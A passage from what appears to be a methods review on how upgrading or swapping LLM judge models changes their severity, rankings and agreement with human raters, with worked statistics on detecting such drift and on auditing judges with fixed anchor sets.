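| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 SD more lenient | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.73 to 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

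Qwen mainly became more lenient, by about the same amount on both sets. The new version also separated clean from flawed proposals better than the old one. Much of the reordering between versions (a tau of 0.61) is noise, since two runs of the same Qwen version reach a tau of only about 0.7.

The new version of Gemma was only 0.11 SD stricter on average across the pool, with a confidence interval that included zero. This average is misleading because larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers scored lowest overall, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-scoring third.

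A newer version's ranking can be better than the old one. Of the six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 agreed most closely with the human reviewers' soundness scores, with a rank correlation of 0.59, while the other five had correlations between 0.29 and 0.35. A team that compared only the two Gemma versions would see that the ranking had changed a lot, but would need human labels to find out that it had improved.

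The new version of Mistral distinguished between proposals less well than the old one. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, so 86% of all pairs of proposals were tied. Its average score also rose, but a team that treated the rise as leniency and subtracted a constant from every score would still have a judge that barely distinguishes between proposals.

The new Mistral still used the content of the proposals, writing a different, specific justification for each one before giving nearly all of them the same mark. When the researchers asked only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for clean ones (a difference of 0.55 SD), whereas the old version listed slightly fewer for the flawed ones. The fault therefore lay in converting an assessment into a number. Changing the temperature, unlike rewording the rubric, made little difference.

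The failure also depended on the task. On 48 code-review items, half with a planted bug, the same upgrade made the judge 0.79 SD more lenient but left separation almost unchanged (1.66 before, 1.50 after). A team that tested the new Mistral only on code would have missed its failure on research proposals.

The effect of these upgrades on a shortlist is less certain because the paper's figures for Gemma and Mistral conflict. The main results put the share of the top 30% of proposals that changes with the judge at 37% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral, while the paper's comparison with repeated runs implies about 38%, 52% and 34%. The 59% figure therefore deserves caution. In all three pairs, replacing the version still changed the shortlist more than rerunning the same version did.

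To test whether a newer model scores differently because it knows more about the subject, the researchers gave both versions in the Qwen and Gemma pairs the same sheet of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions moved by only 0.06 SD, and the interval included zero. Sheets of irrelevant facts changed the gap at least as much, which suggests that the extra text's format, not its content, caused the change. The test is limited because the fact sheets touched on only about 5% of the defects that human reviewers had identified. Better evidence from experts might narrow the gap further.

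In the two commercial pairs, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor set, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash, a smaller model from the same provider. Both newer judges still separated clean from flawed proposals well. On 220 further proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4, and their scores fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6 for 33% of proposals, compared with 12.5% on the anchor set. The anchor set had instead overstated the shift for Gemma.

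The five pairs of older and newer judges show that newer judges are not always stricter, but they are too few to establish how often newer judges are stricter, especially as the researchers chose the pairs. Zhang and Yang treat the results for commercial models as descriptive, because the provider's serving software can change even when the model snapshot is dated.

### Equal correlations and very different severity

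The largest set of version comparisons with human scores comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by Sunkavalli, an independent researcher. Sunkavalli had 12 judges from four providers score 2,377 student essays, each at least three times. The set included 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 essays in English. Sunkavalli preregistered the main hypotheses and reported the ones that failed.

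On the ENEM essays, all the judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but they differed widely in severity. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a difference of 219 points. Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick had the same correlation, 0.53, yet their average scores differed by about 150 points.

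Trained human raters differ far less. On each set of English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range or less, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the most extreme of 11 judges will differ more than two raters do. When Sunkavalli compared standard deviations instead, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

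Five pairs of judges allowed comparisons between versions, all on the ENEM essays. In the table, severity is the judge's average score minus the human average. The averages are rounded, so a shift may differ by a point from the difference between them.

| Upgrade | Severity | Shift | Correlation | Weighted kappa | 90% interval for change in kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 to −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
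| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 to −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 to −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 to −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 to −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

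All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing several pairs. Their direction was unpredictable even within a single product line. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient at one step and 133 points harsher at the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would see an apparent decline of 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores.

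### The refuted hypothesis of silent drift

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that version changes would be silent, meaning that severity would shift while agreement with humans, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, stayed the same. Agreement counted as the same only if the whole 90% interval for the change in kappa lay between −0.02 and +0.02. This is stricter than finding no significant change, since a small or noisy study can miss a real difference.

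None of the five pairs met the requirement. Agreement rose in two pairs and fell in two others, and the interval excluded zero in all four. The result for the fifth pair, Llama, was inconclusive. The evidence therefore refutes the hypothesis in its preregistered form.

Changes in severity may explain why. Weighted kappa penalises a gap in severity, so it should rise as the gap narrows and fall as it widens. All five pairs fit this pattern. Kappa rose for Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, which moved closer to the human average, and fell for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which moved further from it. The Llama judges went from 30 points too lenient to 40 points too harsh, so their distance from the human average stayed nearly the same, and kappa barely changed. Changes in the spread of scores may also have contributed, and five pairs are too few to separate the two effects.

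Correlation stayed level or rose slightly in every pair, including the step to Sonnet 4.6, where kappa fell by about 0.11. A team that tracked only correlation would have recorded a small improvement in that step while the average score dropped by 133 points. For Nova, kappa nearly doubled but correlation rose by only 0.03, so the new version's scores were much closer to the human scale, but it was only a little better at telling strong essays from weak ones.

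Whether a version change goes unnoticed depends on the statistic used to monitor the judge. Even weighted kappa can miss a large shift when a judge goes from too lenient to too harsh by about the same amount. Average scores showed all five changes directly, and Sunkavalli found that re-scoring a small fixed set of essays is usually enough to detect them.

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a shift may come from the model, the serving software or both. The ENEM reference is a single score per essay from websites that correct practice essays, and the dataset doesn't identify the raters. This makes the human average a less reliable baseline but doesn't affect the differences between judges.

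A single severity figure may also obscure variation with essay quality, as it did for Gemma. On the ENEM essays, judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because essays with unusually high human scores include some that the human rater overrated. The English essays had two independent raters, so Sunkavalli addressed this by using one rater to group the essays and the other to measure the gap. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but not on the third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

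### Stricter reviews of the same papers

A later upgrade in the Claude Opus line changed most of the verdicts. The independent researcher Guo had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference, for the November 2026 preprint *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. The models used the official review form, whose ratings run from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and the accept share is the proportion of papers that a model rated 3 or 4. The conference had not yet made its decisions, so no model could have memorised them.

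In a test that Guo registered in advance, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. The drop was almost the same for Google's models, from 68% of 60 papers with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

On a smaller sample of up to 24 papers, five successive Opus versions accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. Most of the fall came in two steps, from 4.6 to 4.7 and from 4.8 to 5. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% in every generation, with no comparable drop. Human reviewers of the same papers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews.

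Guo asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 had a rank correlation of 0.73, while the shares of papers they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. Two runs of the same version had a correlation of 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, though on a smaller sample. The upgrade therefore changed the ranking somewhat, but it changed severity much more.

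Resolution was poor in every version. The 20 models gave a rating of 2 or 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, whereas human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. But as with the new Mistral, the coarse ratings hid distinctions that the model could make. On 40 papers from the previous year with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings scored 0.49 at separating accepted from rejected papers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its percentiles scored 0.66. GPT-6 Astra's ratings scored 0.51 and its percentiles 0.72. Teams whose judges give nearly everything the same mark may therefore recover some resolution by asking for a finer score.

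### Splitting the gap between two versions

A new version may give stricter verdicts because it finds more faults, or because it finds the same faults but applies a higher standard. Guo tried to separate these explanations by swapping critiques between the Opus versions on 79 papers, 22 from the smaller sample and the 57 used for the ranking comparison.

Guo first removed every score and every statement about acceptance or rejection from the reviews. Each version then read the stripped critiques in a fresh session, without seeing the papers, and rated them on the same four-point scale. Combining the results for the two groups of papers gives these accept shares:

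| | Opus 4.6 rates the critique | Opus 5.5 rates the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Critique written by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Critique written by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their original reviews of these papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 65% and Opus 5.5 accepted 14%. Guo divides this 51-point drop into three terms.

The critique term is the effect of replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with an Opus 5.5 critique while the rater stays the same. The accept share falls by 28 points when Opus 4.6 is the rater and by 42 when Opus 5.5 is:

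critique term = [(0 − 28) + (7 − 49)] / 2 = −35

The scorer term is the effect of changing the rater while the critique stays the same:

scorer term = [(49 − 28) + (7 − 0)] / 2 = +14

This is positive, so Opus 5.5 was the more lenient rater of a given critique. The harsher verdicts must have come from elsewhere.

The verdict term covers what the critiques leave out. Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of papers in its own reviews but only 28% when it rated its own stripped critiques, a difference of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the difference was 14 − 7 = 7 points. The older version's verdicts were therefore much more generous than its own critiques seemed to justify, and the newer version had lost most of that generosity:

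verdict term = 7 − 37 = −30

The three terms add up to the full gap (−35 + 14 − 30 = −51) by construction, so the sum is not evidence that the split corresponds to separate processes inside the model.

Several checks support the finding that the critiques became more damaging. When GPT-6.1 Sol rated the same critiques, it accepted 35% to 38% of those from Opus 4.6 and 1% of those from Opus 5.5, so the effect did not depend on models rating their own family's writing. Guo then had another model rewrite all the critiques in neutral language, keeping each technical point. This reduced the critique term from −35 to −24 points, so tone explained less than half of the effect. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

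Most of the extra weaknesses seemed to be real. GPT-6.1 Sol checked them against 30 of the papers and found that the papers supported 83% of the points from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6, and contradicted 5% and 8%, respectively. However, this check relied on a language model, and a point can be accurate without being important enough to reject a paper.

The scorer term is less certain. On the 22 papers from the smaller sample, when the raters could also see the paper, the critique term was −36 points, the scorer term −14 and the verdict term −18. With the paper visible, Opus 5.5 went from being the more lenient rater to the harsher one. Some of the older version's apparent generosity also came from merits in the paper that its critique did not mention.

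The breakdown differed for other product lines. For the two Gemini models, the critique term was again the largest, at −51 points, compared with +1 for the scorer term and −21 for the verdict term. For GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the critique term was only −4 points without the paper but −21 with it.

Zhang and Yang reached a compatible result by a weaker method. They had a language model compare the justifications from old and new judges wherever the score had changed by at least a point. The justifications had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the remaining cases, the new version's assessment of the proposal had changed along with the score.

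### Whether newer judges are closer to humans

Replacing a judge can bring its accept rate closer to the human one without improving its ranking of papers, as the Opus results show. On the smaller sample, the accept share went from 51 points above the human figure to 19 below it, so the newest version was closer to the human level but too strict. Its ranking was no closer to the human one. The correlation between model percentiles and the average human rating was 0.44 for Opus 4.6, rose as high as 0.52 for Opus 5, and was 0.43 for Opus 5.5. These differences in correlation mean little with at most 24 papers per version.

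Human ratings are also a weak standard in peer review. Across 36,464 submissions with three reviews each, one reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two. Guo has registered tests of whether the models' ratings and percentiles predict ICLR's decisions, including whether Opus 4.6 and 5.5 predict them equally well. The test results are due after ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026.

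The evidence is stronger for search relevance, because experts have labelled thousands of examples. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested 23 models from six product lines on two standard collections. Each judge read a search query and a passage and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3. They used two fixed prompts, called UMBRELA and EXAM. With UMBRELA, the judge gives the grade directly. With EXAM, the judge decides how well the passage answers a set of questions about the query, and the grade is derived from those judgments. The table shows how often judges matched the human grade exactly on the 2019 collection.

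| Upgrade | Direct grading | Question-based grading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8% to 36.1% | 15.2% to 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

Llama improved with each new version, although its early versions often failed to return valid scores under the question-based prompt, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Gemini Flash Lite also improved in exact matches. But replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered agreement by 20 points under one prompt and raised it by 6 under the other, and Qwen's changes switched direction from one release to the next. Random variation can't explain differences this large, because three repeated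 runs of the Gemini Flash models varied by less than 0.1 points.

A newer version of a judge may make new errors even if it is clearly better overall. Yu and colleagues counted regressions, which are items that the older version graded correctly and the newer one did not. Under direct grading, the regression rate was 5.7% for the Gemini Flash Lite upgrade in the table and 6.7% for the Llama upgrade, although both new versions were better overall. A team that relies on the judge for a particular kind of item could therefore lose accuracy on those items while the judge's overall accuracy rises.

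Whether a newer judge agrees more closely with human raters can depend on the statistic used. Between Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 and 3.5, exact matches with human grades under the question-based prompt rose from 44.6% to 52.7%. However, the correlation with human grades fell from 0.32 to 0.23, meaning the newest version followed the differences between passages less well.

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested four successive MiniMax models and four sizes of Qwen3 on sets of labelled judgments. They found little evidence of improvement between releases. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and both were steps from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up, not to a newer version. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy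 on the pairwise datasets, and none of those differences was significant.

The MiniMax judges may still have given different verdicts. Yang and colleagues took the items where exactly one of the two versions was right and tested whether one version was right on more of them. If a new release corrects 50 old errors and makes 50 new ones, accuracy stays the same and the test detects no difference, even though 100 items have changed between right and wrong. Unchanged accuracy is therefore compatible with the regressions that Yu and colleagues found.

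Improvement also depends on whether the labels record correctness or preference. Across Norman and colleagues' three successive OpenAI judges, agreement with human labels rose steadily on questions of correctness but hardly at all on questions of preference. More capable models may well be better at recognising wrong answers without being better at predicting what people like.

### Moving to another provider

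Replacing a judge with a model from a different company is usually a larger change than upgrading within a product line. When Zhang and Yang compared their six open-weight judges across families, severity differed by up to 1.6 SD, and tau between rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.56, with a median of 0.30. Tau was 0.61 for the Qwen upgrade and 0.51 for the Gemma upgrade. Even moving from Qwen 3.6 to Gemma 4, both current at the time, shifted severity by 0.82 SD and replaced 40% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%.

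For a benchmark, a change in how systems rank matters more, and this may happen if the new judge weighs the criteria differently. Guo cites a preregistered study by Han and Kim, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which found that replacing a judge with one from another provider changes system rankings. Developers therefore risk choosing the wrong product if they compare a new product's score with another product's older score from a different provider's judge. They can avoid this by having the new judge score both products.

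## Why drift is harder to notice than disagreement between raters

Researchers who compare judge versions have both versions score the same items, so differences are easy to see. Teams that use a judge day to day rarely do this, and they can overlook equally large changes. Drift is harder to notice than disagreement between raters because a drifting judge's scores differ from its own earlier scores, human labelling usually stops after launch, a change in scores looks like a change in the product, and opposite errors can cancel in a summary statistic. Sampling error makes small changes even harder to see.

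### Disagreement with an earlier version

Two raters who disagree have normally scored the same items in the same period, so anyone with the data can count the conflicts. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (2026), a study of errors in text recognition, contains both this kind of disagreement and a judge that changed. In one part of the study, four readers per language chose the better transcription from pairs produced by machines. Their agreement, calculated directly from these choices using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic for several raters, was 0.59 for English, 0.70 for Vietnamese and 0.51 for Chinese.

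The study also used an automated judge to rate how badly each wrong character damaged the meaning of a line. During the study, the provider replaced the judge's checkpoint (its set of weights). The researchers could measure the effect of this change only because they had kept the old ratings and could run their main test on both sets. The test passed if an error rate weighted by the judge's ratings matched readers' preferences more often than an unweighted one in at least two of the three languages. It passed with the new ratings and failed with the old ones. In English, the weighted rate's advantage was 23 percentage points with the new ratings and 16 with the old.

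The new checkpoint may not have caused the difference. The researchers had also changed how they handled errors that the judge left undecided, and the two results differed because of pairs containing such errors. They could investigate the difference only because they had old and new ratings for the same lines, which a team that sends each item to its judge once would not have.

### Scores continue after labelling stops

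Rescoring old items can show that a judge has changed, but human labels are needed to show whether it now agrees with people more or less. Teams tend to collect most of these labels before launch, though nobody seems to have measured how common this is. *Who Drifted* describes rolling comparisons between judge and human scores as the usual industry method for monitoring a judge, but it cites no survey. Such comparisons would require a continuing supply of labels. Where labelling stops, the judge's own scores become the only continuous record of quality.

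A change in those scores then looks like a change in the product. For *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li had one model score about 1,500 chatbot answers under its usual prompt and again under a stricter one. The average helpfulness score fell by 0.152 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answers were identical. On a live product's dashboard, the same fall would suggest that the product had become much less helpful. The team might withdraw a good release or, if it has learned to distrust the judge, dismiss a real decline as a judging problem. Yang and colleagues call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity", because the team cannot tell from the score alone what caused the change.

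A judge that becomes more lenient is likely to attract even less attention, since teams usually set alarms for falling scores. Li's product monitor, for example, responds only to falls. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, most average scores rose, and those increases could not trigger the monitor. Most teams would probably welcome such a rise as an improvement in their product.

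### Errors that cancel

Suppose the team in the 200-item example moves from version A to version B. Version A wrongly failed 15 items and wrongly passed 15. Version B wrongly fails 28 and wrongly passes only 2.

| | Version B passes | Version B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans passed | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Humans failed | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Total | 74 | 126 | 200 |

Both versions make 30 errors, so percent agreement has not changed:

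P = (72 + 98) / 200 = 0.85

The judge's pass rate, however, has fallen from 100 / 200 = 50% to 74 / 200 = 37%. One might expect kappa to register this, since chance agreement depends on the pass rate. But humans passed exactly half of the items, so b is 0.50 and the judge's pass rate a drops out of the formula:

C = 0.50 × a + 0.50 × (1 − a) = 0.50

Chance agreement is 0.50 for any judge on this set, so kappa is still (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The correlation between judge and human verdicts rises slightly, from 0.70 to 0.72. Of the statistics introduced so far, only the mean gap clearly shows the change. It moves from 0 to −0.13, which means that at least 26 of the 200 verdicts are different.

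The cancellation depends on the mix of items. If humans had passed 180 of the 200 and each version kept its error rates, the extra wrong failures would far outnumber the wrong passes avoided. Agreement would fall from 0.85 to about 0.75 and kappa from 0.46 to 0.33. Exact cancellation, as in the balanced set, would be a coincidence in practice, but partial cancellation is enough to make a large change indistinguishable from noise.

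In Li's data, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average correctness score by only 0.008, yet the two models scored 30% of the answers differently. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled in the average. Some scores would also differ between two runs of the same model, so the 30% overstates the effect of the replacement.

Cancelling errors can also mislead a team that checks its judge. Suppose the product's pass rate falls from 50% to 37%, and the team has the judge score the 200 labelled items again. Agreement is still 0.85 and kappa is still 0.70, so the team concludes that the product got worse. If it had also compared the judge's pass rates on those 200 items, it would have found the same drop from 50% to 37% and known that the judge had changed.

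A change of judge can also hide a change in the product. Version B passes 72% of the outputs that humans would pass and 2% of those they would fail. If the product improved until humans would pass 69% of its outputs, version B would pass 0.69 × 0.72 + 0.31 × 0.02, or about 50%. The dashboard would show the same pass rate as before the switch, even though the share of outputs humans would pass had risen by 19 points.

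### The number of fresh labels needed

A team that keeps labelling still has to contend with sampling error. Suppose it has people label 100 new items each week, and the judge's true agreement is 0.85. The standard error of the weekly figure is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 7 percentage points. Weekly results between 0.78 and 0.92 are therefore compatible with a judge that has not changed at all.

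Comparing two periods takes many more items, since both measurements contain sampling error. If the true agreement is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, the number of items needed in each sample is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate, the probability of reporting a change when none has occurred, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the probability of detecting a change of the stated size, at 80%. For a fall from 0.85 to 0.80, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 items in each sample. The number depends strongly on the size of the fall:

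| Agreement falls from 0.85 to | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | 5,300 |
| 0.80 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 250 |
| 0.65 | 70 |

To detect a five-point fall, the team would need nearly as many labelled items in each period as people labelled for the whole of *SciIntBench*. With 100 items in each sample, it would detect the fall about 15% of the time. Some real updates have even smaller effects. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points in the pairwise tests by Yang and colleagues. The calculation assumes that the team draws different items in each period. The team would usually need far fewer items if both versions scored the same ones. More labels would not reveal a fall in version B's agreement on a balanced mix of items, because its true agreement is still 0.85.

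Noise can also look like a trend. If nothing has changed and no figures tie, four weekly figures are equally likely to come in any of 24 orders, and only one of these is a steady decline. With 100 items a week, ties reduce the probability of a steady decline from 1 in 24 to about 1 in 40. A year contains 49 overlapping four-week periods, so the team should expect about one such decline a year from an unchanged judge. The average drop from the first week to the fourth would be about eight points. Someone looking at that chart would probably conclude that the judge was slowly getting worse, and testing for a fall every week makes a false alarm more likely.

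### Large updates and the meanings of "silent"

The evidence on version updates seems to contradict this argument, because many of the changes were too large to miss. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% of papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. A conference that switched from one to the other between one week and the next would be unlikely to blame the drop on weaker research. *LLM Judges as Raters* calls version updates "loud" changes, because severity shifted in all five pairs and agreement with humans clearly changed in four.

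Some updates have smaller effects. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compares eleven steps between consecutive model generations on up to 24 papers. Six steps lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, but the other five changed it by no more than 12, which is about three papers and could easily be chance. The severity shifts in Sunkavalli's essay results also vary in size. Having both versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 took about 100 essays.

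The large shifts were also obvious partly because the researchers used the same items throughout. A school that grades different essays each year could blame the 133-point drop from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 on a weaker year group or a harder question.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "silent". *Who Drifted* calls an update silent if the provider does not announce it. Sunkavalli used "silent drift" to mean drift that left agreement with humans unchanged, whether or not anyone had announced the update. Neither meaning implies that a change is undetectable.

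Whether a provider announces a model change doesn't determine whether users notice its effects. When the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 without announcing it during Sunkavalli's study, the service refused requests, which no user could have missed. Google emails customers about its "latest" aliases, but it can't tell them how the new model will score their items. A team that only reads the email knows that its judge has changed, but not whether the judge's verdicts have changed.

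Rescoring enough fixed items would reveal almost any change that affects a judge's verdicts, but such changes go undetected because routine checks measure other things. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, gave nearly all research proposals the same score, yet none of the 252 responses that Zhang and Yang checked had a formatting error, and the responses were of ordinary length. Monitoring error rates and response lengths would not have revealed the problem, and neither would reading a few of the model's justifications.

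### Abrupt updates that look gradual

A model's weights are fixed when it is released, so switching a judge to a new model changes its verdicts in a single step. The team's averages may still change gradually, because a provider can send a new version a growing share of requests, and parts of a company's own system may adopt it on different dates. Even after an overnight switch, a rolling average mixes old and new verdicts until the averaging period has passed.

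The table shows how both effects would look with versions A and B, which pass 50% and 37% of items.

| Week | Requests sent to version B in a staged rollout | Pass rate in the staged rollout | Four-week average after an overnight switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 48.7% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 43.5% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 100% | 37.0% | 37.0% |

A reader could mistake either column of pass rates for evidence that the product is slowly getting worse. During the staged rollout, the same item could also get different verdicts on the same day, depending on which version of the judge handled the request.

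Abrupt changes to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, looked like a gradual decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three unrelated changes that the company made in March and April 2026. One concerned the default reasoning effort. Another, an instruction to be less wordy, harmed code quality, and the company removed it after four days. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, and according to Anthropic the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation". The company began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

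The changes did not affect model weights or the programming interface (API), so judges that called a Claude model directly through the API would have been unaffected, but judges that ran inside Claude Code could have been affected. Later in the year, Guo ran the Claude judges for *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* inside Claude Code and tested replacing the tool's built-in system prompt with a one-line instruction. The share of papers that Opus 4.6 accepted fell from 82% to 57%, while none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings changed. A provider's edit to a tool's built-in instructions can therefore change some judges' verdicts considerably, even when the team keeps its own prompt and model fixed.

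Requests to one model name may also run on different hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company serves Claude on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations, and has to validate infrastructure changes on all of them. Anthropic requires equivalent results from all three, but a fault on one kind of chip could affect only some of a judge's verdicts, which would shift their average less than if it affected them all.

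A rolling average can make an abrupt update to the judge look like a gradual fall in agreement. Daily figures, separated by model identifier and by the service that handled the request, can reveal the sudden change. Agreement can also fall gradually when the judge hasn't changed, because the items or the human standard can shift over time, as voters' standards did on Chatbot Arena.

### Which premises depend on size

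A team needs to score old items again after a judge update of any size. Even if the accept share drops by 50 points, a team that has only new items can suspect the judge but can't measure how much of the drop the judge caused. The team also needs human labels after every update, because the size of a shift doesn't show whether the new version agrees more closely with human raters.

The larger the shift, the less plausible it is that a change in the product caused it, at least if the product stayed the same that week. If a team updates its product and judge together, even a very large shift could come from either.

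Whether errors cancel out depends more on their pattern than on the size of the change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the 71-point shift between the Llama versions left weighted kappa almost unchanged, while the 19-point shift between the Opus versions lowered it slightly.

Sampling error mainly makes small changes hard to detect. A team could collect enough labels in a few days to detect a 20-point fall in agreement, which takes about 70 fresh labels per period, but detecting a two-point fall takes thousands of labels per period.

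## Fixed anchor sets and fresh human samples

A team can audit its judge by having every version score the same anchor set, or by having people label a sample of the items the judge is grading now. Re-scoring the anchor set shows whether the judge has changed. Labelling current items shows whether the judge agrees with people on them, but a fall in that agreement can have any of the four causes described earlier.

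### Scoring the same items again

In *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint from June 2026, Yitao Li bases this audit on an anchor set, the held-out items with frozen human labels introduced earlier. The team never uses the set to calibrate the monitor of the product. At regular intervals (after every fifth live item in Li's main setup), the current judge scores one anchor drawn at random. Li then calculates

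gap = (y − h + 1) / 2

where y is the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. A gap of 0.5 means that the two are equal. The average gap of the original judge over the whole set serves as the baseline, and Li's e-process, a running measure of evidence, looks for a lasting departure from it.

The gap on each anchor item depends only on the item, its human label and the current judge. A new product version changes the incoming items, but it can't change outputs that the team saved months ago, and nobody edits the labels. If the average gap moves by more than chance allows, the judge must have changed. This doesn't rule out a change in the product at the same time, and the anchors alone can't show which part of the judge version changed.

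The human labels cancel out when the team compares two judge versions on the same anchors:

mean of (y_new − h) − mean of (y_old − h) = mean of (y_new − y_old)

A set of unlabelled items would therefore reveal the same shift in severity. To find out whether the shift brought the judge closer to human raters, the team needs labels that are still valid. Li warns that if the standard behind the labels moves, a change in the gap becomes weaker evidence of judge drift. Judging from the equation, however, outdated labels can't make the gap change, though they can make a better judge look worse. Suppose raters originally passed 100 of 200 anchors and would now fail 20 of those 100. A new judge version that matched today's raters on every anchor would agree with only 90% of the frozen labels, while an outdated judge could still agree with all of them.

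Anchors also have to resemble current items. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two models disagreed about whether to pass a proposal far more often in a wider sample than on the anchors. Li pools all topics in one test and accepts that it has less power to detect a judge that has changed on only one topic, such as coding.

A third requirement, which Li's list of limitations leaves out, is that the anchors stay out of the training data of any model that might serve as the judge. Li's own anchors came from two public datasets, and the creators of one, HelpSteer2, released it for training reward models, which score other models' answers. A later judge might have learned the published labels. Its agreement on the anchors would then rise without improvement on new items, and the team would mistake a real change in the judge for an improvement. Using anchors as examples in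 the judge's prompt, or to tune its rubric, has the same effect. A team can reduce the risk by building anchors from its own unpublished data. A rise in agreement on the anchors but not on fresh items of the same kind is a warning sign.

Re-scoring 200 anchors once costs about 31 cents at the prices in *Who Drifted*, where each call to the stronger judge costs about $0.0016. Long agent transcripts would cost more, but for short texts almost all of the expense is the human labels.

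### Labelling current items

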